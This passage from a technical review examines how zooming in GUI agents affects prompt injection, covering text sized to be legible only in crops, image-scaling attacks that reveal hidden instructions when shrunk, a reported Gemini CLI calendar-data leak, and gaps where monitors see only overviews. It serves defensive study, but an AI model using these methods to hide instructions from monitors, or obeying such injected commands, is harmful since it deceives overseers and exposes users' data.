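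On V* Bench, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, the wrong crop lowered accuracy by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner. Neither change was statistically significant. Putting mistakes into the written reasoning instead lowered accuracy by 13.09 and 8.20 points, respectively.

The paper concludes that the models largely ignored their crops. But the written reasoning may already have described the original crop, in which case the models could have answered from that description. Liu, Pan and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for crops that were enough to answer the question on their own. Giving this model the wrong crop lowered its score by 3.66 points, a significant but still small drop.

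Part of the explanation is that V* Bench rarely requires a zoom. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced every crop with a black rectangle of the same size. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 84.29% on V* Bench, against 97.38% with real crops. They then wrote 300 harder questions about crowded street scenes, shelves, maps and documents, where the decisive detail was too small to make out at a glance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.00% on these with real crops and 12.00% with black ones.

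An empty crop may be worse than no crop. Eight of the nine models scored lower on the harder questions with black crops than without a zoom tool, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 14.33% to 8.33%. Most of the differences are small, though, and each model took the black-crop test only once.

Real crops also made some right answers wrong. Zooming corrected 129 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and spoiled 15. For GPT-5.4, it corrected 75 and spoiled 20 of the roughly 43 that had been right. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since the questions are nearly impossible without zooming. Even so, the 4% that UI-Venus-72B lost on ScreenSpot-Pro is clearly not a universal error rate.

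Models can often recognise a useless crop when asked. Liu, Gong and colleagues showed a model three kinds of crop from 50 aerial images and asked whether each contained enough information to answer the question. The model answered yes 63% of the time for the correct region, and 19% of the time for either a plausible but irrelevant region or a random one. Its accuracy on the questions was 52% with the correct region, 10% with the plausible one and 12% with the random one. In a separate test on 150 images, the model almost entirely ruled out a region after seeing that its crop was irrelevant.

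A GUI agent could use the same check before it clicks. The check would probably work less well against a convincing fake button, because a crop of the button appears to contain what the agent is looking for.

Some agents find the right object but report the wrong position. Shi and colleagues let models choose their own zooms on architectural drawings and convert the coordinates themselves. Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL counted the symbols about as accurately as when a program split the drawings, but only 64% and 21% of their points, respectively, landed close enough to a symbol. When the program converted the coordinates, those figures were 95% and 70%. A click that misses for this reason could look like the result of an attack, even though the model identified the right object.

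### What an outsider could provoke

None of these studies used pages designed to cause such errors, so we can only infer how useful the errors would be to an attacker. Lookalikes seem the easiest to exploit, because an advertiser can draw a button that matches the surrounding page. A deliberate decoy could be much more convincing than the accidental ones in these benchmarks.

Exploiting lost context takes more control over the layout. An outsider usually can't set the edges of the crop, but can decide what lies close together. ZoomClick's crops can be as small as 768 pixels on a side, and a crop of that size centred on a button leaves out a label 400 pixels to the button's left. Someone who owns the whole page could put the text that reveals a button's real purpose that far away. An advertiser could do this only within the advertisement, although the crop might happen to leave out the page's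 own "Sponsored" label.

A site owner can also choose cramped layouts, odd styling and small type, though the user controls the browser's zoom level. Unfamiliar views are a poor way to steer an agent to a particular button because their effects are hard to predict. In *GUI-Perturbed*, the new styling corrected almost as many answers as it spoiled. But an attacker who could test many versions of a page against the model could keep whichever one produced a useful mistake.

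## Can text be placed so that only a zoomed view reveals it?

On a large screen, letters can be big enough for an agent to read in a crop but too small to read in the overview. Whether this happens depends on the height of the letters, the size of the screen and the model's image limit. For the newest models, only a narrow range of heights works, and an attacker who doesn't know the user's display would have trouble choosing a height within it.

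### How small is too small?

Take capital letters 12 pixels high, about what a browser draws for body text at its default size, on a screen of 3840 × 2160 pixels. Claude models before Opus 4.7 receive such a screenshot at a width of 1456 pixels, because Anthropic limits their images to 1568 pixels on the long edge and about 1.15 megapixels in total. The letters reach the model at a height of

12 × 1456 / 3840 ≈ 4.5 pixels

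Newer models accept 2576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 tokens, so the letters arrive at

12 × 2576 / 3840 ≈ 8 pixels

A crop at native resolution restores the letters to their full height of 12 pixels. The overview can become even coarser in long sessions, because a stricter size limit applies to every image once a request contains more than 20. Anthropic advises developers either to drop old screenshots or to keep each side of every image within 2000 pixels. In a screenshot reduced to 2000 pixels wide, the same letters are about 6 pixels high.

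A 1920 × 1080 pixel screen needs only 2,691 tokens, so it fits within the newer limit without downscaling, and a crop only magnifies the text. Anthropic recommends against larger screens because they hurt performance, so this case is probably common.

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested which of these heights seven current models can read. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain grey background, with a thick red ring around the code so that the model didn't have to search for it. They recorded the capital-letter height at which each model read half of the codes exactly, on backgrounds from 1024 × 768 to 8000 × 6000 pixels.

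The results for Claude follow the image limit closely. On the largest background, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one. When Vohra and Xu applied the older limit to current models, the smallest readable letters grew by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5.

They also predicted the height of the smallest readable letters on a 7680 × 4320 image. A 3840 × 2160 screenshot has the same shape and reaches these models at the same size, but it is shrunk half as much, so its smallest readable letters should be half as tall. The middle column below is inferred by halving the predicted heights, and the right-hand column is measured.

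| Model and setting | Smallest readable capitals, overview of a 3840 × 2160 screen | Smallest readable capitals, 1024 × 768 image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.5 px | 4.2 px |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.5 px | 4.7 px |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 6.5 px | 4.2 px |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, lowest | 13 px | 4.4 px |
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" | 7 to 8 px | 4.1 to 4.2 px |

Text that only a crop reveals must have a height between the values in the two columns. For Sonnet, that means capitals about 4 to 5.5 pixels high, or a font size of 6 to 8 pixels. The 12-pixel letters from the calculation are too big to hide from any of these models except Gemini at its lowest setting. They would be readable even under the older limit, though only just for Haiku, whose threshold there is about 10 pixels. OpenAI's default setting keeps the overview at full size, so text can't be hidden from it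 by shrinking.

*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) found a similar floor using eye charts of clean digital text. Most of the models tested read at least 90% of characters correctly at heights down to about 5 pixels. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read 27% correctly. GPT-4o, from 2024, needed 7.2 pixels, so better models, as well as larger image limits, have narrowed the range.

An attacker on a web page can choose the font size but not the user's monitor, display scaling or browser zoom. If the operating system scales everything to 150%, capitals meant to be 5 pixels high become 7.5 pixels high, and Sonnet could read them in the overview. Very wide desktops suit the attacker better. If an agent captures two 3840 × 2160 monitors side by side in one screenshot, the newer Claude limit shrinks 12-pixel letters to 4 pixels, and even ordinary body text becomes hard to read without a crop.

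These thresholds may be too high or too low for a real page. A model might read a sentence at a smaller size than a random code, because it can use context to fill in blurred characters. But a line in a real page's footer has no red ring around it, so a model can overlook it even when it is large enough to read.

### New pixels and magnification

A zoom can supply detail that the overview lost, or it can spread the same detail over more tokens. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*. They collected 2,753 cases in which an open model of seven or eight billion parameters answered a question about an image wrongly, then correctly after a zoom on the right region. They kept the first image fixed and varied only the zoomed view, either enlarging the pixels the model had already received or supplying the original ones. To rule out lucky changes,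 they repeated both versions with random regions.

When the first image had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, enlarging what the model had already received fixed 47% to 73% of the failures, while enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. Depending on the benchmark, 23% to 50% of the failures needed pixels the model had not yet received. That share was only 12% to 23% when the first image had four times fewer pixels than the original.

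Even the older Claude limit reduces the pixel count of a 3840 × 2160 screenshot only about sevenfold, so if Claude behaves like these smaller models, most of its gain from zooming on such a screen comes from magnification.

Enlarging the image helped because the model could not use the information already in it while a word occupied only a few tokens. This is consistent with a proof by Shi and colleagues that enlarging an image by interpolation, which fills in new pixels by blending their neighbours, adds no information about what the image shows. For text, Ge and colleagues found that magnification stopped helping at about four times the original size per side, and going further made answers worse.

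Magnification can improve a model's accuracy even when the overview is at full resolution. Vohra and Xu asked several models 601 questions about small details in photos, first with the whole photo and then with an overview and up to nine overlapping tiles. On the 304 questions whose photos Claude received at full size, tiles still raised Haiku's accuracy by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3. On the other 297, whose photos were shrunk, the gains were 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet.

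Most of those questions concern objects. The clearest case for text is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model in the eye exam. It could read capitals 5.4 pixels high on the smallest background but needed 9.0 pixels on a 4096 × 3072 background, although its host shrank neither image. It would usually miss letters 7 pixels high in the large image but be able to read them in a crop, even without any downscaling.

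This difference determines who else could find the text. If the overview still contains the letters but the agent fails to read them, a monitor with a copy of the overview can enlarge it and look again. If shrinking has erased the letters, only someone with the original pixels can find them.

### How text size affects injections

A model has to read an injected sentence before it can obey it, and the two thresholds seem to lie close together. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, took 1,000 harmful requests, rendered each in black on a white 1024 × 1024 image, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. These are the percentages of requests with which the models complied:

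| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 px | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 px | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20 px | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |

Capitals are about 70% as high as the font size, so a 6-pixel font has capitals about 4 pixels high and a 10-pixel font about 7. Compliance rises steeply over the font sizes at which text becomes legible, then levels off. An attacker therefore loses little compliance by using the smallest text the model can read.

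Reading the text is not enough for an attack to succeed, though. A follow-up paper, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan, 2026), treats success as depending on whether the model can parse the text and whether it then refuses. The models in the first experiment also had no other task, whereas a GUI agent is working on something for its user.

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested injections that competed with a user's request. The user asked a question about a scanned document, and the attacker had written an instruction into the image telling the model to call a particular tool. Instructions in ordinary language worked in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When another model repeatedly rewrote the text based on the target's responses, the rates rose to 47%, 47% and 85%. An attacker who relies on a crop to reveal the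 text would probably need to rewrite it in the same way, and would have to test it through the zoom.

Faint text is another way to hide an instruction, but it doesn't combine well with small text. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. With eight copies of the text in the image, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 7.4% of the time at font size 10 and 37.6% at size 30. At size 50 the rate fell to 23.6%, because larger letters covered less uniform parts of the picture. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which blending the letters into the picture pixel by pixel hid them well but never succeeded more than 10% of the time.

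Website owners already hide instructions in text too small for a zoom to reveal. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Of these, 1,358 used tiny text, defined as a font size of one pixel or less. No display can draw a legible letter that small, so a crop would show at most a line of specks. These injections target programs that read a page's underlying text. Text that a zoom could make legible, such as capitals 5 pixels high, would have counted as visible. The researchers found only 236 visible injections on the live pages, so text that only a zoomed view reveals must be rare on the web, if it exists at all.

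### The fine-print injection study

The closest published experiment concerns text that people could read but don't. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) chose 39 tasks on 19 real websites, such as booking a flight or renewing a licence, and made six altered versions of the page for each task, 234 in total. They ran six agents on every version, and 39 people each did six of the tasks. Agents and people received the same fictional personal details, including an income, a credit score and a health insurance number, and instructions to protect privacy.

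The new attack, fine-print injection, made a privacy policy pop up before the task was complete. Buried in the policy's text were harmful commands and language that made collecting irrelevant private data sound legitimate. The attack counted as successful against an agent that carried out the command, for instance by opening a phishing page and entering sensitive data there, or against a person who agreed to the policy and then entered such data.

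The other five attacks were form fields asking for irrelevant private data, a phishing link, a paid membership switched on by default, emotional appeals to buy a membership, and a link that froze the page. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| | Fine print | Private data fields | Phishing link | Deceptive default | Emotional appeal | Freezing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 17.9 | 7.7 | 0 | 74.4 | 0 | 0 |
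| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 23.1 | 38.5 | 97.4 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.4 | 76.9 | 38.5 | 87.2 | 2.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.0 | 25.6 | 2.6 | 100 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0 | 17.9 | 5.1 | 94.9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 100 | 0 | 7.7 |
| People | 89.7 | 74.4 | 38.5 | 76.9 | 69.2 | 10.3 |

Of the 39 people, 38 (97.4%) accepted the altered policy, and 35 then entered sensitive data. The paper is inconsistent on two of the human figures. Its text gives 35.9% for the deceptive default and 66.7% for the emotional appeal. If the first figure is correct, people were much more careful than the agents rather than about as careless. Operator's low rates are also less impressive than they look, because it completed only 48.7% of the fine-print tasks, compared with 97.4% for GPT-4o.

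Chen, Ma and colleagues conclude that people fail because they skip the policy, while agents fail because they read every word on the screen with equal weight and can't tell when a command doesn't belong there. If so, small text would be a very effective way to reach an agent without its user noticing.

However, the study varied the attack, the task and the model, but not the size of the text or how the agent viewed it, so it doesn't compare an overview with a crop. People missed the commands through inattention, not because the text was too small to read. The paper describes every agent as working from screenshots, but Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 don't accept images. Those two must have received the policy as text, so letter size could not have affected them.

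The claim that agents weigh all text equally is also inferred from their behavior. Tang and Shin measured attention directly in small open models as they transcribed photos of packaging, books and signs. The models tended to focus on the largest print and skip the fine print, and training on blurry text moved some attention to the smaller words. If GUI agents have the same habit, a crop can lead them to read fine print that was already legible in the overview, because the crop leaves out the larger text.

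### Who misses the text?

The text is easiest to hide from the user. On a 27-inch monitor with 3840 × 2160 pixels, capitals 5.5 pixels high are about 0.86 millimetres tall, roughly the smallest print that a person with normal eyesight can make out from 60 centimetres away. Anyone who looked closely could read the text, but a user who has delegated a task has little reason to look, and the fine-print study suggests that most people would not read it even at a comfortable size.

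Small text could make a real difference when a monitor or filter sees only the overview. Suppose a developer has a second model check each overview for injected instructions, or logs only the overview for later review. The agent would read a hidden line in the crop, but the second model or reviewer would miss it. In a loop like ZoomClick, the crops exist only inside the program between one call and the next, so an ordinary log of screenshots and clicks would leave them out. An investigator could see that the agent clicked the wrong button but find nothing in the log to explain why.

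Anthropic's safeguard may not have this gap. Its classifiers automatically scan what the computer use tools return, and when they flag a possible injection, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. The documentation gives screenshots as its example, but a zoomed image is also a tool result, so the scan presumably covers it.

The agent usually can't read the text until it zooms, and it tends to say so. When the codes in the eye exam were less than half the readable height, no model read any of them correctly, and very few answers claimed to. Models are less reliable about admitting this when they can guess. Vohra and Xu looked at questions about photos that a model answered correctly with tiles and wrongly without them. Without tiles, the two Claude models and the two Gemini models said they couldn't tell in about half of these cases. The Gemini models gave confident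 wrong answers in 43% to 48% of the cases, which was nearly all of the rest, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

An agent that notices its own uncertainty is more likely to zoom, which can help or harm the user. If an attacker has put a command in small text, zooming exposes the agent to it. But small text can also contain a fact that the attacker hopes nobody will read, such as the price of a preselected membership, and zooming helps the agent catch it. A scam that relies on unread fine print is therefore more likely to work on an agent that guesses confidently from the overview.

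### What stands in the attacker's way

An agent chooses where to zoom based on its task, and most of the screen never appears in a crop. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, ZoomClick's first crop covers a quarter of the area and its second about 9%. Claude can choose a much smaller region, such as one of 596 × 335 pixels, which covers 2.4%. An agent would therefore usually miss a line of tiny text in a random corner.

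However, an attacker who owns the page knows where the booking button is and can put the text next to it instead of in a random corner. An advertiser can do the same within the advertisement. This objection is fairly weak for a page built for the attack, though it is strong for injections scattered across the web.

The effect of hidden text also depends on how the agent uses the crop. ZoomClick takes only a point from each crop, so hidden text might shift the click but can't easily start a new task. Claude keeps the zoomed image in the conversation, so the text can influence far more than a single click.

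The other objection is that text must be legible to work. If an agent can read it in a crop, a scanner given the same crop can too, and ordinary software can often find it in the page's code. An adversarial perturbation contains no words for such a scanner to find. The text is hidden only from someone relying on a coarser image than the agent's, and a developer can fix that by giving the monitor the same images.

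Small text is a poor general-purpose hiding place because it requires a large screen, the right letter height, a zoom in the right place and wording that the model will obey. An attacker who only needs to get past the user could write the same command at normal size in a privacy policy, which 38 out of 39 people accepted. Small text is worth the extra effort mainly against a system that carefully checks its overviews but doesn't check its crops. Nobody has published how often the attack would succeed against such a system.

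### Enlargements that invent characters

A zoom can also produce text that was never on the screen. Interpolation enlarges a blurred character and leaves it blurred, but super-resolution uses a neural network to predict the missing detail, and the prediction can be wrong. If shrinking has made an 8 and a 3 identical, the network has to guess which one to draw, and the result may look sharp even when the guess is wrong. Tang and Shin report from earlier research, without testing it themselves, that such networks can invent details because they work largely on single words without the surrounding context, and that their mistakes carry over to the model that reads the enlargement.

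Super-resolution is dangerous for a GUI agent because it removes the blur that shows a reading is uncertain. An agent that can't make out a digit in an account number might zoom again or ask the user. After super-resolution, it would see a definite digit and have no reason to do either.

Vision-language models can also invent text on their own. On Tang and Shin's blurry photos, two versions of Qwen3-VL inserted 1.83 and 1.26 wrong words for every actual word, sometimes in endless repetitions. Training on such photos cut this to 0.80 and 0.60. In the eye exam, by contrast, models rarely claimed to read illegible codes, probably because a random code doesn't suggest plausible words the way a food label does. Half-legible buttons and invoices are more like food labels in this respect.

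An agent that can recapture its screen at native resolution does not need super-resolution. Super-resolution is tempting when a sharp original is unavailable, as with a scanned form or a compressed remote desktop.

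## Does zooming protect against images that change when they are shrunk?

An image-scaling attack uses a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows something else after software shrinks it. The overview therefore contains the attacker's content, while a crop at native resolution shows the harmless picture. Small text is the opposite case, because it can be legible in a crop and illegible in the overview. Zooming shows the agent what is really on the screen, but only after the agent has read the overview, and few loops have a rule for what to do when the two views disagree.

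### How the attack works

Xiao and colleagues introduced image-scaling attacks in 2019, and a year later Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained why they succeed. The attacker has a source image S, meant for people, and a smaller target image T, meant for the model. They look for the smallest change Δ that makes the shrunken source match the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂²

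subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first line adds up the squares of the pixel changes, and keeping that sum small keeps the picture looking like S. The second line requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within a small tolerance, ε, of the matching pixel in T. Every pixel value in S + Δ must also stay between 0 and 255. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, but because the problem doesn't involve the model, the same picture works on any model behind that resizing step.

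The attack is possible because some resizing methods ignore most of the pixels. In an example from Quiring, Klein and colleagues, a row of nine pixels shrinks to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six are not used. Suppose all nine are light grey, with a value of 200. If an attacker sets the third, fourth and seventh to 0, the shrunken row is black, although two-thirds of the original row is still light grey. If a nine-by-nine image is shrunk this way both horizontally and vertically, 9 of its 81 pixels determine the whole result.

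The share of pixels that a method reads, r, has an upper limit:

r ≤ (σ / β)²

β is the shrink ratio (old width divided by new width), and σ is the kernel width, the number of neighbouring pixels along each axis that contribute to a new pixel. At a ratio of 4, nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels, uses at most one pixel in 16. Bilinear resizing with a kernel two pixels wide uses at most one in four, and bicubic resizing with a kernel four pixels wide can use them all.

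Attackers can hide their changes more easily when the resizing method reads fewer pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people. With resizing methods from the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries, most participants missed the hidden picture once the scaling ratio passed 5. With bilinear and bicubic resizing from the Pillow library, participants always spotted it, because Pillow widens its kernel as the ratio grows and so reads more pixels.

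They recommend area averaging as the remedy, which gives every pixel in a block equal weight. They designed two attacks to beat it. Both still made a classifier label the shrunken image as the target every time, but they had to overwrite so much of the source that the target was visible at full size. Area averaging therefore stops an attacker from hiding the change, which protects a person who checks the picture but does much less for an unattended agent whose user never looks at the screen. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* adds that most scaling defences fail against an attacker who exploits weaknesses in the resizing step and the model together.

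Screenshots usually shrink by a ratio of less than 5. For a screen 3840 pixels wide, the ratio is about 1.5 on newer Claude models and 2.6 on older ones. On the newer models, a desktop would have to be 12,880 pixels wide to reach a ratio of 5. At 1.5, even a kernel two pixels wide covers every pixel. The resizing method still matters, because nearest-neighbour resizing would skip more than half of the pixels even at 1.5.

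### Attacks on real products

The early attacks targeted image classifiers, many of which needed a fixed input size such as 224 × 224 pixels. With a vision-language model, the hidden picture can contain a written instruction. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, described working attacks on Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line agent), Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company.

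The most serious demonstration was on Gemini CLI. A user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture that contained an instruction when shrunk. The agent then used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. It didn't ask for confirmation because the Zapier connection's default settings approved every action automatically. Trail of Bits reported that the attack worked on the other products too, but described no comparable leak. Its post gives no success rates. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture rather than the one the model received, so even an attentive user would have missed the instruction.

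AllMind, a news-summary site, reports that Google did not consider this a vulnerability in the default configuration because the user first has to disable safeguards. Both accounts can be right, because Gemini CLI may ask for confirmation by default while the standard Zapier setup turns that off.

Google does not appear to have announced any change to how its products shrink images. The severe Gemini CLI flaw it fixed in April 2026 was a different problem, in which the program automatically trusted its working folder when it ran unattended (The Hacker News, 2026). Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, to show users exactly what the model receives, and to require confirmation before sensitive actions. Requiring confirmation would have stopped the calendar leak whatever the image contained.

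An attacker can discover how a closed product resizes images. Trail of Bits did this with test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which shrink differently under different resizing methods. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the cells in coloured grids. Accuracy dropped whenever the cell edges lined up with the edges of the model's patches, and the spacing of the drops revealed the patch size. They also added blank margins and repeated the test to find the size to which a model resizes images. The method worked on GPT and Claude models through ordinary queries.

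All of Trail of Bits' examples appear to involve pictures given directly to the product, where the attacker controls every pixel that gets resized. Screenshots are harder to attack. The browser may first rescale a picture to fit the web page, and the agent's software then shrinks the whole screen, so the pixels that remain depend on the picture's position. If the software keeps every second row, for example, scrolling the page by one pixel makes it keep the other rows, and the hidden picture disappears. Attackers can plan for some of this, as Aichberger and colleagues did, but nobody seems to have published a classic image-scaling attack on a GUI agent's screenshots.

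### Words that emerge from textures

Some images that change when shrunk don't depend on exact pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to hide short commands in busy scenes such as pine forests, woven baskets and peeling paint. At 512 × 512 pixels, the texture obscures the letters. Shrinking the image removes the texture and leaves the letters, much as squinting does.

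To train the generator, the researchers produced thousands of candidate pictures and kept those in which Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, missed the hidden message at full size but read it at 64 × 64. They trained the generator on these pictures and repeated the process. For the final test, they combined 30 messages with 10 scenes to make 300 pictures, which they didn't change after seeing how the target models responded. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash each described every picture and any text in it at both sizes. Another model, given only the description, judged whether it contained the hidden message. An attack counted as successful only if the target model missed the message at full size and recovered it from the shrunken picture.

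At 64 × 64, the average success rate was 58.75%, ranging from 54.33% for Gemini to 62.67% for Qwen. An existing generator that can embed text-like patterns in scenes reached 41.08%. The same 300 pictures worked much less well when they shrank less:

| Shrunken size | Shrink ratio | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
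| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to current agents. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, a picture 512 pixels wide reaches newer Claude models at about 343 pixels, close to the 336 in the table. Older Claude models would receive it at about 194 pixels, between the second and third rows. Some of the 5.60% may be due to chance, since a model can miss a faint message in one attempt and notice it in the next. For the 58.75% to apply, the agent's software would have to shrink the screen far more than current commercial models require.

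Area averaging gives almost no protection here. In a separate test on 100 pictures with a smaller Qwen model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area averaging. Averaging smooths away the texture but keeps the letters, which would explain the result. Zhao, Ji and colleagues had more success with ScaleGuard, a detector that compares a picture at several sizes.

### From reading to acting

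The same study tested what happens when an agent meets one of these pictures on a web page. The browser window measured 1920 × 1080 pixels. On the left were two text fields, a menu, three harmless buttons and ten elements that counted as harmful if the agent used them. On the right was one of the pictures, at 512 × 512. These are the percentages of runs in which each agent stated the hidden message and in which it took a harmful action:

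| | Stated the message, baseline | Stated the message, attack | Harmful action, baseline | Harmful action, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.33 | 67.67 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | 12.67 | 30.33 | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Assuming each condition covered all 300 cases, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Increases that small could be due to chance. The agents noticed the messages much more often than they acted on them.

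The experiment probably overstates even how often agents would notice the messages. The task told them to inspect the picture for a "hidden textual cue", identify it and then use the page's controls, an instruction that someone booking a train wouldn't give. The experiment also didn't control how much each agent's software shrank the screen, so it can't show that shrinking caused the agents to read the messages. They may have found some of them just because they were told to look.

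### Chameleon's higher figures

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports much higher success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack program makes a small change to a large picture (4368 × 4368 pixels, for example), sends the result to the model, scores the response and adjusts the change, for up to 50 rounds. A search that accepted only improvements succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, and a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly varies its better attempts, succeeded in 91. The abstract instead gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt.

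Part of the difference from the 58.75% comes from how the attacks were set up and tested. Chameleon can keep trying until the target model gives the desired response, while Zhao, Ji and colleagues made their pictures without feedback from the target models. Chameleon was also tested on only one model, with 20 pictures, and its attacker could start with an image much larger than most screens.

A bigger problem is that a success may mean only that the model gave a wrong answer, which is far easier to cause than making it read and follow a hidden command. The paper separately measures how often the altered picture led to an unintended classification or response, and those figures are identical to the success rates, 87% and 91%. Zeeshan and Satti also report no control in which Gemini received the same altered picture without shrinking, so the errors could come from the altered pixels themselves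 rather than from anything that appeared during resizing.

The changes may also have been visible. For the simpler search, the average distance from the original was 0.0847 on a scale where 1 is the full range of pixel values, equivalent to about 22 steps out of 255. That is about 21 decibels on the measure of visual similarity that Quiring, Klein and colleagues used, and they treated only values above 25 as a strong match.

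Other figures are inconsistent. The program queries the model in every round, but the paper reports an average of 23.4 rounds per successful attack and only 12.47 queries per trial. The abstract also claims that the attack reduced decision accuracy by over 45% in multi-step tasks, but the results section contains no such test. Chameleon is reasonable evidence that repeated feedback helps an attacker, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often shrinking would make a GUI agent follow a hidden instruction.

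### What a second look can correct

Suppose an attacker overcomes these obstacles and places a picture on a page. The picture looks like a landscape at native resolution, but in the overview it looks like the button the agent wants. The analysis below is inferred from how the loops work.

ZoomClick could be fooled by such an image. The quadrants in its agreement test are smaller than the screen, so they shrink less or not at all. The fake button would probably be missing from them, and the model would point somewhere else. ZoomClick would then fall back on the whole-screen answer, which comes from the view the attacker manipulated.

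The first crop would then show the landscape. If the real button is also in that crop, the model can still find it, and zooming has defeated the attack. Otherwise the model will probably click something else, so the attacker has caused a wrong click but can't control where it lands.

A hidden instruction is more dangerous to an agent such as Claude, which keeps earlier images in the conversation. The attacker makes the text legible in the overview, so Claude has little reason to zoom. If the instruction calls for an immediate action, the agent may obey before it sees a crop.

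If Claude did zoom in, it would find no writing in the picture. A careful agent would treat this as a warning, since ordinary text doesn't vanish when enlarged. But the instruction would still be in the conversation, and a model can stick to its first reading, as DeepEyes did with the television remote. Nobody has tested whether current models notice when a message disappears.

A program, rather than the model, could look for the disagreement. The simplest approach is to shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) found that two such comparisons, based on the distribution of brightness, missed a small black square in the corner of an image because it changed too little of the whole. They could miss a small altered picture on a large screen for the same reason.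 Comparing one crop at a time would help, since the picture fills more of a crop than of the whole screen.

Better detectors exist for attacks that depend on exact pixels. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) detected 99% to 100% of attacks that changed the whole shrunken image. For small local changes, checking for regularly spaced patterns caught 90%, but an attacker who knew about this method could evade it. Methods that examine the pixels directly caught at least three-quarters and were harder for such an attacker to evade.

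For a monitor, this attack is the reverse of the small-text problem. A monitor that receives only native-resolution crops would miss the message, as would a person reviewing full-size screenshots. Hu and colleagues demonstrated a related problem with images that manipulated one model but looked benign to another that resized them differently. A monitor therefore needs the resized images the agent receives, not just the originals.

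### When the crop is shrunk too

A crop shows the harmless picture only if it reaches the model at or near native resolution. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, ZoomClick's first crop would reach newer Claude models unchanged, but older ones would shrink it from 1920 × 1080 to 1456 × 819, a ratio of about 1.3. The overview's ratio would be twice that, so an attack picture computed for the overview would probably fail in the crop. This doesn't rule out a picture designed to work at both ratios.

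The closest evidence comes from *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), which studied the opposite effect, using pairs of pictures that differ visibly at full size but become identical, bit for bit, after shrinking. For example, if software shrinks a picture by averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels, adding 20 to one and subtracting 20 from the other leaves the average unchanged. A pattern of such changes can add a mark to a picture without altering the shrunken version.

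One of the models that Cakiroglu and colleagues targeted, VisualPRM-8B, divides a picture into nine tiles and also receives a thumbnail of the whole. The tiles shrink by a factor of 2 and the thumbnail by a factor of 6. In all 20 pairs made for this model, the two pictures were identical in every shrunken tile and in the thumbnail. So an attacker can design a single picture for two resizing steps at once, and looking at smaller regions doesn't help if each region still shrinks in a way the attacker has planned for.

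When two pictures reach a model as identical data, no amount of further reasoning or attention to that data can distinguish them. The agent needs a different view, such as a crop at native resolution. An attacker might use this effect to hide a third digit of a price in the shrunken screenshot. Zooming would then help the user if the agent zoomed in on the price.

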